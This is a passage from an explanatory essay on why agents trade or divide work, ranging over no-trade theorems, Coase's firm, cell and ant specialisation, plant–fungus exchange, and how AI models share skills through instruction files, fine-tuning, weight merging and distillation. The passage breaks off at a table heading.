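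People who reason only one step ahead would still bet. In Milgrom and Stokey's example, the first player might consider only whether the second would accept at 3 and at 4, find that a simple calculation favours the bet in both cases, and so learn nothing from the acceptance. Uneasy Money's *More on Arrow's Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021) objects to the assumption that everyone can work out the equilibrium price, because that removes any need to explain how prices form. But *Preferences, common knowledge and speculative trade* argues that a version of Milgrom and Stokey's result holds even if people disagree about how to interpret evidence and don't dislike risk, provided they can make contracts covering every possibility.

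The theorem does not apply to the villages' trade in grain and cloth, because it assumes that people have already made all such trades. Shared beliefs may stop agents betting against one another, but they don't change how much land or how many workers each village has.

### Two AIs and a game of pennies

*Will AI Trade?* (Li and Deng, December 2025) examines whether limits on computing power could make AIs trade even if they had the same beliefs. It finds that AIs with equal computing power may fail to settle into a no-trade state, while AIs with slightly different power can do so.

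One of Li and Deng's examples is Matching Pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first player gets one point if the choices match, and the second gets one if they differ. Each AI commits in advance to a pattern that it repeats forever, and more computing power means a longer pattern. Li and Deng ask whether the two can approach a Nash equilibrium, where neither player could do better by changing only its own choice.

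If the first AI repeats heads-tails and the second repeats heads-tails-tails, then over six rounds each position in one pattern meets each position in the other exactly once. The first AI wins half the rounds. It could win two-thirds by always playing tails, a gain of only a sixth of a point per round. The AIs can make this gain as small as they like by using longer patterns that still differ slightly in length.

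If the patterns have equal lengths, the same pairs of choices recur each time the patterns repeat. At least one AI wins no more than half the rounds, and it could win them all by changing its pattern to suit the other's. So one of them can always gain at least half a point per round, and they never approach an equilibrium. This result depends on forcing each AI to use its full power. If the AIs may choose shorter patterns, one of them can always gain at least a third of a point per round, even if their power differs.

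Li and Deng count an equilibrium as "no trade" and a failure to reach one as trade, which the older theorems don't justify. The simplest of them, as *Learning and Belief Based Trade* describes it, covers people who dislike risk, start with the same beliefs and already hold goods in an arrangement that no trade could improve for everyone. Such people don't trade in a Nash equilibrium, but that doesn't mean people trade whenever there is no equilibrium. And if the initial arrangement can be improved, people may trade a lot in equilibrium, as the two countries do in Krugman's model.

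The game is also very different from an exchange of goods. The players own nothing and make no offers, and one player's win is always the other's loss, so no deal could benefit both. They don't adjust to each other during play, because each fixes its pattern at the start. The game therefore gives no reason to think that an AI with spare chips would refuse to swap some for another's spare electricity, though Li and Deng warn that markets could stop functioning if companies' AIs have slightly different computing power and always use all of it.

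## Why do firms, bodies and insect colonies divide work without trading?

Someone who owns two farms can move grain from one to the other without selling it. Companies move people in a similar way, although they don't own them. A clerk who moves from accounts to shipping usually does so because a manager told him to, not because shipping bid more for his time. Economists taught that prices direct workers and materials to wherever they are worth most, which seems to leave nothing for a manager to do. Coase (1937) asked in *The Nature of the Firm* why firms nevertheless form and have managers direct the work.

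Prices can sometimes coordinate work that a manager would otherwise direct. In the Lancashire cotton industry, a weaver could rent power and workshop space and get looms and yarn on credit. Coase rejected the idea that firms exist because someone has to coordinate a complicated division of labour, since prices can do that too, as they did in Birmingham's gun trade.

Coase argued that using prices has a cost. A buyer has to find out what the prices are, then negotiate a separate contract for each purchase. An employee instead signs one contract, agreeing to follow instructions within certain limits in return for pay. This is especially useful when the buyer can't foresee what she will need. A café owner who doesn't know which cakes will sell next spring can hire a baker now and decide each morning what to bake. Coase called these expenses "marketing costs", and economists now call them transaction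 costs, according to a guide to his work (Essential Scholars, 2023).

A firm therefore doesn't abolish trade. Its workers still trade their labour for wages, but they no longer have to trade with one another.

### Where a firm stops growing

Even if giving orders is cheaper than buying, one firm doesn't make everything. Coase thought this was because each extra task tends to cost more to organise as a firm grows, and managers make more mistakes about where to use people and materials. A firm grows until organising one more task inside costs as much as buying it outside or as it would cost another firm to organise.

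Suppose a furniture maker needs dozens of tasks done, and each takes the same labour whoever does it. Buying a task outside costs 12 hours of searching and negotiating. Organising the first task inside costs one hour of management, the second costs two, and so on. The firm should organise 12 tasks itself and buy the rest. A new invention such as the telephone could change either cost:

| Effect of the telephone | Cost of organising task number *n* inside | Cost of buying a task outside | Tasks inside the firm |
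|---|---|---|---|
| None | *n* | 12 | 12 |
| Halves the cost of organising | *n*/2 | 12 | 24 |
| Halves the cost of buying | *n* | 6 | 6 |
| Halves both | *n*/2 | 6 | 12 |

Coase expected the telephone and telegraph to make firms larger, because they made it cheaper to manage people at a distance. But he added in a footnote that firms would shrink if the telephone reduced the cost of using the market more than it reduced the cost of managing. A sales tax makes firms larger, because they pay it on parts they buy but not on parts they make.

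### Wanting different things and knowing different things

Part of the cost of organising a firm is agency cost, such as the bonuses needed to win over some of Sialkot's football cutters. A firm whose workers want different things may also have to pay inspectors or lose money through bad decisions.

Sharing information takes time and effort even among people who want the same things. Suppose a woman owns a hundred bakeries, and every manager is honest and shares her goals. If each sends her a daily report that takes five minutes to read, reading them all takes over eight hours, and she finishes too late to act on them that day. Summaries would be quicker to read, but they might leave out that the school opposite one shop is closed on Friday. If she lets the managers decide for themselves, two of them might bake for the same wedding.

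If her managers didn't share her aims, she would need inspectors as well as reports. Common interest would therefore remove the need for inspection as a limit on the size of a firm, but she would still be limited by how many reports she could read. Few workforces agree as completely as her managers do, but the cells of a body come close.

### Cells with the same genes

A human body grows from one fertilised egg, which divides into trillions of cells. These cells carry nearly the same genes, but different genes are active in different cells, so a nerve cell and a liver cell look and behave very differently. When a liver cell releases sugar into the blood, a muscle cell can burn it without giving anything in return.

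Natural selection can favour such generosity because of what the cells have in common. A liver cell leaves no descendants after the body dies, but eggs and sperm carry copies of its genes. The biologist W. D. Hamilton put the general principle into a rule in 1964. A gene for helping relatives spreads if

*rb* > *c*

where *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, *b* is the number of extra offspring the relative has as a result, and *r* measures how closely related they are. For cells with identical genes, *r* is 1, so helping pays whenever it produces more offspring than it costs. Queller (2000), in *Relatedness and the fraternal major transitions*, argues that close kinship made cooperation possible both in animal bodies and in insect colonies, and allowed some members to leave reproduction to others.

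The cells of a body don't stay identical, however. Each division can introduce errors into the genes, and cancer begins with errors that make a cell divide when the body doesn't need it to. If such a cell and its descendants divided once a day, there would be over a million of them after twenty days. The cancer cells outnumber their neighbours for a while, though they nearly always die with the body. Shared descent removes most of the conflict between cells because they start with the same genes, but once some cells differ, selection can favour the ones that multiply fastest. The definition of an individual in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* therefore requires only that conflict among its parts is low.

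### Helpers and breeders

Common interest explains why cells help each other without trading, but not why they specialise. *The evolution of division of labour in structured and unstructured groups* (Cooper, Frost and colleagues, 2021) describes three ways a group can gain when some members help and others reproduce.

One reason to divide work is that doing more of a task can make it more efficient. In some green algae, a cell has to grow to the size of a whole daughter colony before it can reproduce at all, much as a surgeon needs long training before operating. Another reason is that some tasks interfere with each other. In certain bacteria, photosynthesis releases oxygen, which destroys the enzymes they use to capture nitrogen, so doing both at once in the same cell would disrupt nitrogen capture.

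Members may also differ from the start. This is less common among clones, though cells in different positions can have different opportunities.

Finally, a group can gain from specialising even if nobody differs at the start and nobody gets better at anything. A simplified version of the model of Cooper and colleagues, with two identical cells, shows how. Each cell divides its effort between helping and breeding. Its number of offspring equals the share of effort it puts into breeding, and its chance of surviving to have them equals the amount of help it receives, including any it keeps for itself. Multiplying the two gives its expected offspring:

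| Share of its help that a cell gives to the other | Offspring if both split their effort evenly | Offspring if one only helps and the other only breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0 |
| Half | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Three-quarters | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| All | 0.5 | 1 |

If both cells split their effort between helping and reproducing, each has a half chance of producing half an offspring, so the pair averages 0.5 offspring. If one cell puts all its effort into helping the other, the other is certain to survive and can put all its effort into reproducing, so the pair produces one offspring. The pair does twice as well because the help goes to the cell with more offspring to lose.

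But the cells have to settle which of them will help. If each picked a role at random, both would pick the same one half the time and leave no offspring, because either neither bred or neither survived. Their average would then be 0.5 at best, no better than if they had never specialised. Cooper and colleagues found that in larger groups, too, division of labour with random roles can evolve only if returns to specialising accelerate, meaning that twice the effort more than doubles the result. Otherwise the cells need a way to coordinate, such as a chemical signal. They share the bakery owner's information problem, but because they have no conflict of interest, they don't face the equivalent of dishonest managers.

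Cooper and West (2018) modelled how far specialisation would go in *Division of labour and the evolution of extreme specialization*. They found that large efficiency gains and little conflict within the group usually favour division of labour, and that selection then tends to push it to an extreme, where some individuals depend completely on help from others. The University of Oxford's summary of their work, *The evolution of division of labour*, adds that even a group with a good deal of conflict may divide its labour if its members can't survive or reproduce without cooperating.

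Cooper also thought biologists had overlooked how evenly a group shares the benefits of help. The more evenly it shares them, the less a helper gets back from its own effort, and the more likely selection is to favour division of labour. The two cells follow this pattern, since specialising is disastrous if the helper keeps all its help but harmless if it gives half away.

### Ants that start out alike

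Clonal raider ants have no queen. The workers all reproduce at the same time, without mating, so a colony produces batches of nearly identical ants of the same age. In *Division of labour in colony defence in a clonal ant*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether these ants still take different roles in defence. They set up 36 colonies of four or eight workers, all 77 days old and from the same clone. They put a dead ant of another species into each colony three times, an hour apart, and recorded which workers tried to sting it.

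The ants behaved very differently from one another. In one trial, an ant met the intruder 14 times and never stung it, while another tried to sting in 13 of its 18 encounters, for more than ten minutes in total. Many ants were also consistent from trial to trial. Li and colleagues ranked the ants in each colony by how strongly they defended it, and the correlation between rankings in the second and third trials was 0.41 in colonies of four and 0.46 in colonies of eight. Between the first and second trials, it was 0.28 in the larger colonies and only 0.17 in the smaller ones, and the lower figure could easily be due to chance. The behaviour of individual ants also varied more in the larger colonies.

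Li and colleagues think some ants need less provocation than others to attack. The experiment is good evidence that near-identical animals can take on different roles, but not that the colonies gained from it. Larger colonies stung the intruder more, but this is expected because they had twice as many ants. *Mutualism and division of labour* makes the general point that a group can divide its labour without any benefit to its members.

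Comparisons between species suggest that larger colonies benefit from stronger division of labour. Turner, Bell-Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *Larger colony sizes favour greater division of labour between queens and workers*, compared up to 546 ant species. In some, workers and queens are about the same size, while in others the queen is more than 300 times larger. Species with bigger colonies tend to have a larger size gap between queens and workers, and workers with less ability to reproduce. This division could have caused colonies to grow, so Turner and colleagues used family trees of the species to estimate which changed first, and found support for colony size as the cause. Because the family trees are uncertain, they repeated much of the analysis on 400 possible versions. Bell-Roberts, Turner and colleagues (2024), in *Larger colony sizes favoured the evolution of more worker castes*,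 also linked colony size to the number of types of worker. An ant colony can support more specialists as it grows, without the customers that Smith's nail-maker needed before he could specialise.

Most ant colonies have more internal conflict than a body. Only 42% of ant species have completely sterile workers, and in another 47% workers can produce sons but not daughters. Kinship is part of the reason. An ant's father has only one set of genes, so sisters with the same father share all of his genes and, on average, half of their mother's, which gives them a relatedness (*r*) of 0.75. If the queen mates equally with two males, the average falls to 0.5. By Hamilton's rule, selection then favours giving up one offspring to help a sister only if she gains more than two, whereas a clone would need to gain just over one. Turner and colleagues note that selection also starts to favour workers that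 stop one another from breeding when the queen has about two mates. Such policing is an agency cost, like an inspector's wages in a firm.

### Kin and unlike partners

Biologists use the term "major transition" for an event in which individuals that once lived separately form a larger individual. Queller, in *Liberté, egalité, fraternité*, distinguishes fraternal alliances, between relatives, from egalitarian ones, between unlike partners:

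| | Fraternal | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Cells in a body, insects in a colony | A cell's nucleus and its mitochondria |
| Members | Alike and interchangeable | Unlike |
| First advantage | Economies of scale | Division of labour |
| Some members leave reproduction to others | Yes | No |
| What controls conflict | Kinship | Dependence on each other |

Relatives have the same abilities, so at first they gain only from being in a larger group. A larger clump of cells may be harder to eat, for example. Relatives can divide their work later, as the cells of a body do when they develop into different types. Partners of different kinds can gain from dividing the work from the start, because each can already do something the other can't. They resemble Ricardo's England and Portugal, whose production costs differed before they traded.

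### Plants and root fungi

Many partners of different kinds keep exchanging goods without ever merging into one individual. For example, many plants give some of the sugar they make, which contains carbon, to fungi that live on their roots and supply them with phosphorus from the soil. According to *Mycorrhizal fungi control phosphorus value in trade symbiosis with host roots*, a plant may give up to about 20% of its carbon to its fungi. The exchange rate is the amount of carbon a fungus receives for each unit of phosphorus it supplies.

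*Carbon–phosphorus exchange rate constrains density–speed trade-off in arbuscular mycorrhizal fungal growth* (2026) tested whether fungi and plants exchange phosphorus for carbon at a stable rate. The researchers grew several strains of fungus with the same kind of host plant, used a robot to photograph each network as it spread, and estimated from the images how much carbon and phosphorus had been exchanged. The strains grew in very different ways, but all received the same amount of carbon per unit of phosphorus they delivered. The estimates depend on the researchers' method of inferring flows from the shape of a network, and the constant rate was found with only one kind of host.

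Whiteside, Werner and colleagues (2019), in *Mycorrhizal Fungi Respond to Resource Inequality by Moving Phosphorus*, tracked phosphorus with fluorescent particles and found that fungi also move it through their network from rich patches to poor ones. A fungus might get more carbon for phosphorus where roots are short of it, just as a grain merchant gets a higher price by carting wheat to a town with a bad harvest.

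None of this proves that plants reward the fungi that serve them best. *Digging Deeper* discusses an experiment on pines, which get nitrogen from a different group of fungi. Root tips with more nitrogen received more carbon, even when they had no fungus on them. The tree may send carbon wherever it detects nitrogen, whether or not a fungus supplied it.

The exchange between plant and fungus can also break down if one side no longer needs it. In the model in *Restricting mutualistic partners to enforce trade reliance*, plants that can take up enough phosphorus for themselves give their fungi less carbon, the fungi then supply less phosphorus, and trade eventually collapses. Trade can survive if the fungi reduce the plant's own uptake. We would not expect a liver cell to do this to a muscle cell, but the plant and the fungus reproduce separately, so a fungus that gave its phosphorus away would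 leave fewer descendants than one that got carbon for it, however many seeds the plant produced.

Agents with a common interest can specialise without trading. Fungi and liver cells are both specialists, but only the fungi need something in return. Common interest doesn't always require kinship. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy from food, descend from a separate cell that another cell engulfed long ago. They still do a different job from the rest of the cell, but they can now reproduce only inside their host, which would die without them, so each has a large stake in the other's survival.

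## How fully can AI systems copy, combine and keep skills?

Copying an AI model passes on every skill in its weights. To add a skill the model lacks, a developer has to write instructions for it, train it further or combine its weights with another model's. These methods take more work than copying, and some damage skills the model already has.

### Paying for training once

Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, calls the advantage of copying "train-once-deploy-many". Developers commonly train a leading model on tens of thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, but each copy needs only a few dozen to run. If training took 30,000 GPUs and each copy needed 30, the same chips could then run a thousand copies.

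Epoch AI argues that this gives AI increasing returns. Let *T* be the amount of computing that goes into training a model and *I* the amount that goes into running it. The argument makes two assumptions. The first is that twice as many copies of a model produce twice as much. The second is that a developer can train a model less and make up for it by running it more, for example by having it attempt each task several times and picking the best result. If dividing *T* by some number means multiplying *I* by that number to the power *c*, then output is proportional to

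*I* × *T*<sup>*c*</sup>

Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that *c* is around 1, with a lot of uncertainty. If *c* is 1, a company that doubles its computing for both training and running copies gets four times the output, because it has twice the computing to run copies on and the better training makes that computing twice as productive. If *c* is 0.5, the company gets about 2.8 times the output.

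Under this formula, dividing up the chips is wasteful. If *c* is 1 and two companies each get half the chips a single company could have had, each produces a quarter of what the single company would, so together they produce half. Training many separate models is wasteful for the same reason, unless a specialist needs much less training than a model that can do everything.

The formula only holds within limits. Epoch AI says that developers can usually swap one kind of computing for the other over a range of a few powers of ten at most. More training eventually stops improving a model's performance at a given task, and every piece of output needs some computing. Selling more output may also lower its price. The first assumption leaves out the coordination costs that Becker and Murphy described. A thousand copies may well do a thousand times the work of one if they serve separate customers,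 but they could get in each other's way on a single project.

### Writing a skill down

If one copy of a model works out how a particular company keeps its accounts, the model's owner can pass this on to other copies as text. Other companies' models can read the same text.

Many developers now write skills down in a standard form, as a folder with an instruction file and sometimes programs, templates or examples. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted about two million of these folders in circulation in *SkillsBench*, though some may be duplicates. Half of the instruction files they could measure were shorter than about 1,200 tokens (words or pieces of words).

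Li and colleagues measured how much the files help by giving AI systems 87 tasks from eight fields, most of which would take a human specialist at least an hour. They tested 18 combinations of a model and a harness, the program that connects the model to its files and tools. Each combination tried each task three times with the files and three times without. The files explained how to do a kind of task but didn't contain the answers, and the systems had to find the right file themselves.

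The files raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 combinations improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points. The gain was largest in natural science (from 42.0% to 70.8%) and smallest in mathematics (from 45.7% to 55.4%). Li and colleagues think that files help most with specialised procedures that were rare in the models' training data.

Sharing the files did not make the models equally good. These four all used the same harness:

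| Model | Pass rate without files | Pass rate with files |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51.5% | 67.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 32.7% | 58.4% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 18.1% | 34.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 16.0% | 20.1% |

MiniMax M2.7 with the files did slightly better than GLM 5.1 without them. But GLM 5.1's lead grew from about 15 points when neither model had the files to over 23 when both did. A weaker model may not be able to follow instructions that a stronger one can use, just as the artist who wanted to make fractals got little from software written for mathematicians.

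The systems were also bad at writing files for themselves. When three of them wrote their own instructions before attempting the tasks, they scored 8 to 12 points lower than with no files. Sometimes they never opened the files they had written, and sometimes the files were wrong. These systems had no experience of the tasks to draw on, so this doesn't show that a copy can't pass on what it has learned.

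### Why a context fills up

Instructions take up space in a copy's limited context, which also has to hold the task, the documents the copy has read and the results of everything it has tried. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report on a Chinese company's models, describes a design for contexts of a million tokens. A context of that size has room for about 800 median-length instruction files, out of the two million in circulation.

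Extra instructions may stop helping long before the space runs out. In *SkillsBench*, the files raised pass rates by 19 points on tasks with two or three folders, but by only 10 on tasks with four or more. Files of ordinary length raised them by 21.5 points, and the most exhaustive ones by only 0.7. The tasks with the most material may have been harder to help with, but Li and colleagues also found cases where a system followed a file instead of using a better method that it would otherwise have chosen. On 13 of the 87 tasks, the systems did worse with the files than without them.

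Readers of *Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right* disagreed about how much this matters. One pointed out that you can paste one copy's context into another's, but the second copy eventually runs out of room. The essay's author replied that a summary would usually be enough, since most of the job-specific knowledge a worker needs is who the colleagues and customers are and what they want. The success of short files partly supports this reply. Another reader thought a skill might not make sense outside the context where a copy learned it, because the copy's notes could rely on other things it had picked up.

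### Training a model further

A developer can avoid the limit on context by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on examples of the skill so that the weights store it. The developer has to collect the examples and pay for the training, but afterwards every copy of the new weights has the skill without needing material about it in the context.

Training a model on a new skill can make it worse at others, because skills share weights. The same weight may help the model both translate French and add fractions. If the new examples contain no fractions, nothing in the training keeps that weight at a value that works for adding them. AI researchers call this loss of earlier skills catastrophic forgetting.

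The loss can be small. *Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Kuaishou, a Chinese technology company, further trained a model published by Alibaba. The model's score rose from 54.0 to 72.9 on business tasks that use tools, and from 39.4 to 64.5 on reasoning in a specialised domain. Its score on general reasoning fell from 77.1 to 75.3.

Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing examples of old skills into the new training, or by using an earlier version of the model as a teacher for skills they want to keep. They can also keep the old weights. Someone who forgets their Latin while learning law can't return to an earlier version of themselves, but a company can store both versions of a model and use them as two specialists, each for what it does best.

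Fine-tuning could also make it harder for copies to share skills later. If each copy kept adjusting its weights as it worked, the copies would gradually become different models. One reader of *Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right* thought they might then be unable to exchange individual skills. The owner could still clone a copy that had learned something valuable, but the clone wouldn't have what the others had learned.

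### Averaging the weights

Merging is an attempt to combine the skills of several models in one by doing arithmetic on their weights. Suppose a maths specialist and a coding specialist are both trained from a base model in which one weight is 0.50. Maths training raises it to 0.58, and coding training lowers it to 0.44. The simplest method averages the two changes, +0.08 and −0.06, and adds the result to the base model's weight. The merged weight is 0.51, so most of what the two specialists learned at this weight has cancelled out.

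This method only makes sense if a given weight does a similar job in both models. That usually requires the models to have a common origin, as Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*. A model consists of layers of small units, and the order of the units within a layer is arbitrary. In one model, the first unit might respond to edges in a picture and the second to colours, while an equally good model has them the other way round. Averaging these two models would produce two units that each respond to a muddle of edges and colours. Ten units can be arranged in more than 3.6 million orders, and real layers have far more than ten. Models fine-tuned from the same base keep the order they inherited.

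They also tend to stay close together. Under some simplifying assumptions, Song and Zheng give an upper limit on how much worse the average of two models can be than the models themselves. The limit rises with the square of the distance between the models' weights, so doubling the distance quadruples the limit.

Merging can work quite well when the models share a common origin. For *MergeBench*, He, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained specialists in instruction following, maths, languages, coding and safety from several small open models, then merged them using eight methods. The best methods kept up to about 80% of the specialists' performance in models with two or three billion weights, and over 90% in models with eight or nine billion. He, Zeng and colleagues suggest that tasks compete for room in a small model. This resembles the limit Artis and colleagues put on their agents, which could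 gain one skill only by giving up some of another, though in merged models the limit seems to loosen as the models grow.

They also compared merging with training a single model on all five fields at once. The single model generally did better in those fields if the tasks didn't conflict, but it lost more of its other abilities.

Merging is less useful for models whose makers never planned to combine them. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) merged different selections from twelve public fine-tuned versions of each of four base models. Of the six methods they tried, only the simplest reliably produced a model that beat the base model and all its fine-tuned versions, and the gain was generally under 1%.

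Companies have nevertheless used merging in commercial models. *Command A* (2025), a report from Cohere, describes averaging the weights of expert models from different fields and adjusting each expert's share by trial and error. A larger share usually improved the merged model in that expert's field, but the developers found it much harder to predict how much worse the model would get in other fields.

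### When merging fails

Some merges fail badly. In *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026) combined a maths specialist and a coding specialist, both derived from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved.

| | School maths | Competition maths | Short programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths specialist | 83.8 | 53.6 | 34.1 |
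| Coding specialist | 82.4 | 41.4 | 59.8 |
| Plain average of the two | 23.0 | 5.8 | 13.4 |
| Repaired average | 82.4 | 30.2 | 51.2 |

Both specialists could solve more than 80% of the school maths problems, but the average of the two solved only 23%.

Lee and colleagues wanted to predict such failures before anyone builds the merged model. They measured disagreement between the specialists as the variance of their changes at each weight. In the example with the weight of 0.50, the average of the squared changes is 0.005, but the square of the average change is only 0.0001. The difference, 0.0049, is the variance, which is the part that averaging removes. Their risk score rises with the square root of the variance. A cut-off on the score picked out five of the seven failures in their first 22 merges and none of the fifteen harmless ones. They then correctly predicted the results of twelve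 out of fourteen further merges.

The score also rose as they trained the specialists for longer, so more specialised models can be harder to combine by averaging. With the same training settings, the score grew roughly with the square root of the amount of training, so four times as much training would about double it. When they trained two specialists harder, one on Japanese text and one on biomedical research, each got better in its own field, but the pair's score crossed the cut-off and the plain average failed.

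The repair in the last row of the table discards the smaller averaged changes in each layer and shrinks the rest, on the theory that disagreement between the specialists has turned the small ones into noise. It prevents the collapse but loses much of the specialists' skill. The repaired model solved 30.2% of the competition problems, while the maths specialist solved 53.6%.

*Transport and Merge* (2026) tries to merge models with different designs by estimating which units in one correspond to which units in the other. In one test, a small Malay-language model gained more from larger source models than from smaller ones. All these models were versions of Meta's Llama, so the test doesn't show that the method can combine models with nothing in common.

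### Learning from another model

Distillation works even if the two models' weights don't match, because the student model learns from the teacher model's outputs. In the offline version, the student trains on answers the teacher has already written. In the on-policy version, the student writes its own answer, and at every step the teacher calculates its own probability for each possible next token. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

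Developers can measure the gap between the two with a formula called the KL divergence,

Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*)

where *p* is the student's probability for a token, *q* is the teacher's, and the sum covers all the tokens that might come next. Suppose there are only two, and the student gives each a probability of 50% while the teacher gives them 90% and 10%. The divergence is about 0.51. Once the student has moved to 80% and 20%, it is about 0.04. The student gets this feedback on its own mistakes, which a teacher's finished answers might never contain.

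*DeepSeek-V4* reports using this method to combine skills that its developers had trained separately. They first trained expert models in fields such as mathematics, coding and instruction following, then used them as teachers for a single model that does all the work afterwards. Like identical agents who split up a search for new methods, the experts divide up the learning but don't trade.

The Kuaishou team trained six specialists from one model, then tried to put all six skills back into it to test how much of each skill survived. The last column shows how much of the specialists' average gain over the original model each method recovered.

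| | Average score | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.10 | 0% |
| Best offline distillation | 70.96 | 24.2% |
| Best weight merging | 71.61 | 42.3% |
| Best earlier on-policy method | 72.95 | 79.8% |
| The team's own method | 73.57 | 97.0% |
| Six specialists, each in its own field | 73.67 | 100% |

The team's method starts by averaging the weights of the original model and all six specialists. The averaged model is poor as a final model, but it makes a better student for the specialists to teach because its probabilities are closer to theirs. For example, the original model and the general reasoning specialist agreed on 69% of the 32 most likely next tokens, and averaging raised this to 75%. The student then practises mostly on questions that a specialist answered correctly and the original model didn't. To limit forgetting, a frozen copy of the starting student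 acts as a seventh teacher. This stage used about 42,000 new questions, and the team then briefly trained the student further on skills that still lagged.

The 97% recovery is less impressive than it sounds because the specialists were less than four points better than the original model. Kuaishou also tested four of the six skills only on private benchmarks. In a second experiment, with a smaller public model and five fields, Liang and colleagues recovered 97.5% of the gain, but an earlier method had already recovered 94.1%. Still, both experiments suggest that a developer can combine specialists from a common origin with very little loss if it does more training.

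In *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026) try to avoid the extra training. They run each specialist over a few hundred of its own answers and calculate, layer by layer, the weights that come closest to reproducing what every specialist does. The combined model was more accurate on average than either of the two specialists. This method also requires the specialists to share a base model.

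### What a competitor can copy

Most of these methods work best inside one company, which has all the weights. A competitor would need the following:

| Route | What a competitor needs |
|---|---|
| Running more copies | The weights |
| Written skills | The files, and a model that can use them |
| Merging | The weights, and usually a model with the same origin |
| On-policy distillation | A running teacher that reveals its probabilities |
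| Offline distillation from answers alone | The answers |

A company that keeps its model's weights secret prevents others from copying the model or merging it with their own. If it also hides the model's probabilities, it prevents the usual form of on-policy distillation. But customers still see the answers they buy, and can use them to train a competing model. The company can forbid this in its terms of use, but to enforce the ban it has to identify who is breaking it, which is hard because their questions look much like other customers'.

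Training a model on specialists' answers alone may not recover much of their gain. In Liang and colleagues' main experiment, fine-tuning the original model on the specialists' correct answers recovered only 10.7% of the gain, and the fine-tuned model scored lower than the original on two of the six skills. They note that other researchers recovered most of the gain with this method when the specialists had stayed close to the original model. A competitor whose model was much weaker than the teacher might also gain more, because it had more to learn.

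Some companies publish their models' weights. Song and Zheng list widely used models from Meta, Mistral AI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Google that anyone can download and build on. Kuaishou started from one of Alibaba's models and so avoided the cost of training one from scratch.

An AI or its owner may hesitate to use another AI's weights even when they are freely available. One reader of *Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right* asked how an AI that receives another's weights could make sure the result still served its own interests. The reader compared weights to software libraries, which are free to copy but take work to fit into a project and may contain something harmful.

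### Do rival models still differ?

*Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right* claims that each leading company quickly adopts what the others invent, so their models are so alike that you can nearly rank them on a single scale. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) examines this with a mathematical model and data.

In the mathematical model, each developer decides how much to invest in skills such as coding and maths, aiming to win as many comparisons with its rivals as possible without spending too much. A developer's production function describes how much skill it gets from a given investment. If two developers have identical production functions, there is an equilibrium in which they make identical AI models.

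A theorem extends this to developers that are nearly alike. If their production functions differ by at most a small amount ε, both in the skill they get from any investment and in what they gain by investing a little more, there is an equilibrium in which their investments differ by at most some multiple of ε. Raman and colleagues also measure how similar the proportions of skills are in the two models, where 1 is an exact match. This similarity falls short of 1 by at most some multiple of ε², so halving ε cuts this limit to a quarter. The theorem requires returns to investment that diminish fast enough, and an equilibrium that small changes don't upset.

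Comparative advantage can keep developers specialised in different skills. In Raman and colleagues' example, an investment of *x* in coding gives the first developer log(1 + *x*) units of coding skill, but the same investment in maths gives it only a quarter as much maths skill. For the second developer, these rates are reversed. Users care equally about both skills, and each unit of investment lowers a developer's payoff by as much as losing one comparison in 18. In one equilibrium, the first developer invests one unit in coding only, and the second invests one unit in maths only. Each wins two-thirds of the comparisons in its own subject and one-third in the other.

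Neither developer has a reason to change its investments. If the first invested slightly more in coding, its share of wins would rise by 1/18 per unit, which only just covers the cost. Investing in maths would raise its share at half that rate. But if it learned to turn investment into maths skill more than half as well as the second developer does, it would start investing in maths too. Passing on methods can therefore begin to end this kind of specialisation well before the two developers are equally good. In the model, they do not trade with each other and specialise only because it helps them compete.

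However, similar models do not prove that developers have similar strengths. In another example, two developers with very different production functions end up with almost exactly the same proportions of skills.

Raman and colleagues' evidence comes from ratings on LM Arena, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Their data cover 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. From July 2024 onwards, the gap between the leading model and the tenth-ranked one shrank by 53%, and the gap between the leader and the fiftieth-ranked one by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew 2.4 times. On the usual scale for such ratings, a model 100 points ahead wins about 64% of its comparisons.

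Developers also improved most where they were furthest behind. For every ten points a developer trailed the leader in a category, its next model tended to gain 4.8 more points there. This fits the essay's claim that companies quickly absorb each other's advances, although the data can't show whether they copied a rival's methods or worked out their own.

The models still had different strengths. Raman and colleagues adjusted the ratings for each developer's overall level and each category's difficulty. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer was either better in every quarter or worse in every quarter than its overall level would predict. Cohere's models, for example, were consistently better at creative writing. Google's and Meta's models had similar profiles, relatively strong in creative writing and relatively weak in coding and maths. But these differences have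 been shrinking after growing at first, and most of the other combinations moved above and below the predicted level.

People have also been spreading their use across more models. Raman and colleagues studied traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models, and calculated an effective number of developers from their shares of the traffic. Four developers with equal shares would give an effective number of four, but one with 90% and another with 10% would give only about 1.2. The effective number grew by a factor of 2.7 between January 2025 and August 2026. But OpenRouter handles only part of the world's AI use and sometimes picks the model itself. Customers may also choose a model because it is cheaper or faster, even if another has the same skills.

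## Do artificial agents divide work and trade in experiments?

Copies of an AI model start with the same skills, but they may have other reasons to divide work. Researchers have looked for such reasons in pairs of simple agents that play a video game and in teams of language models. Others have given artificial agents fruit to swap, or made them pay for the right to act. The experiments differ in whether the researchers built in differences between the agents, and in whether each agent had its own reward:

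| Experiment | Differences between agents | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
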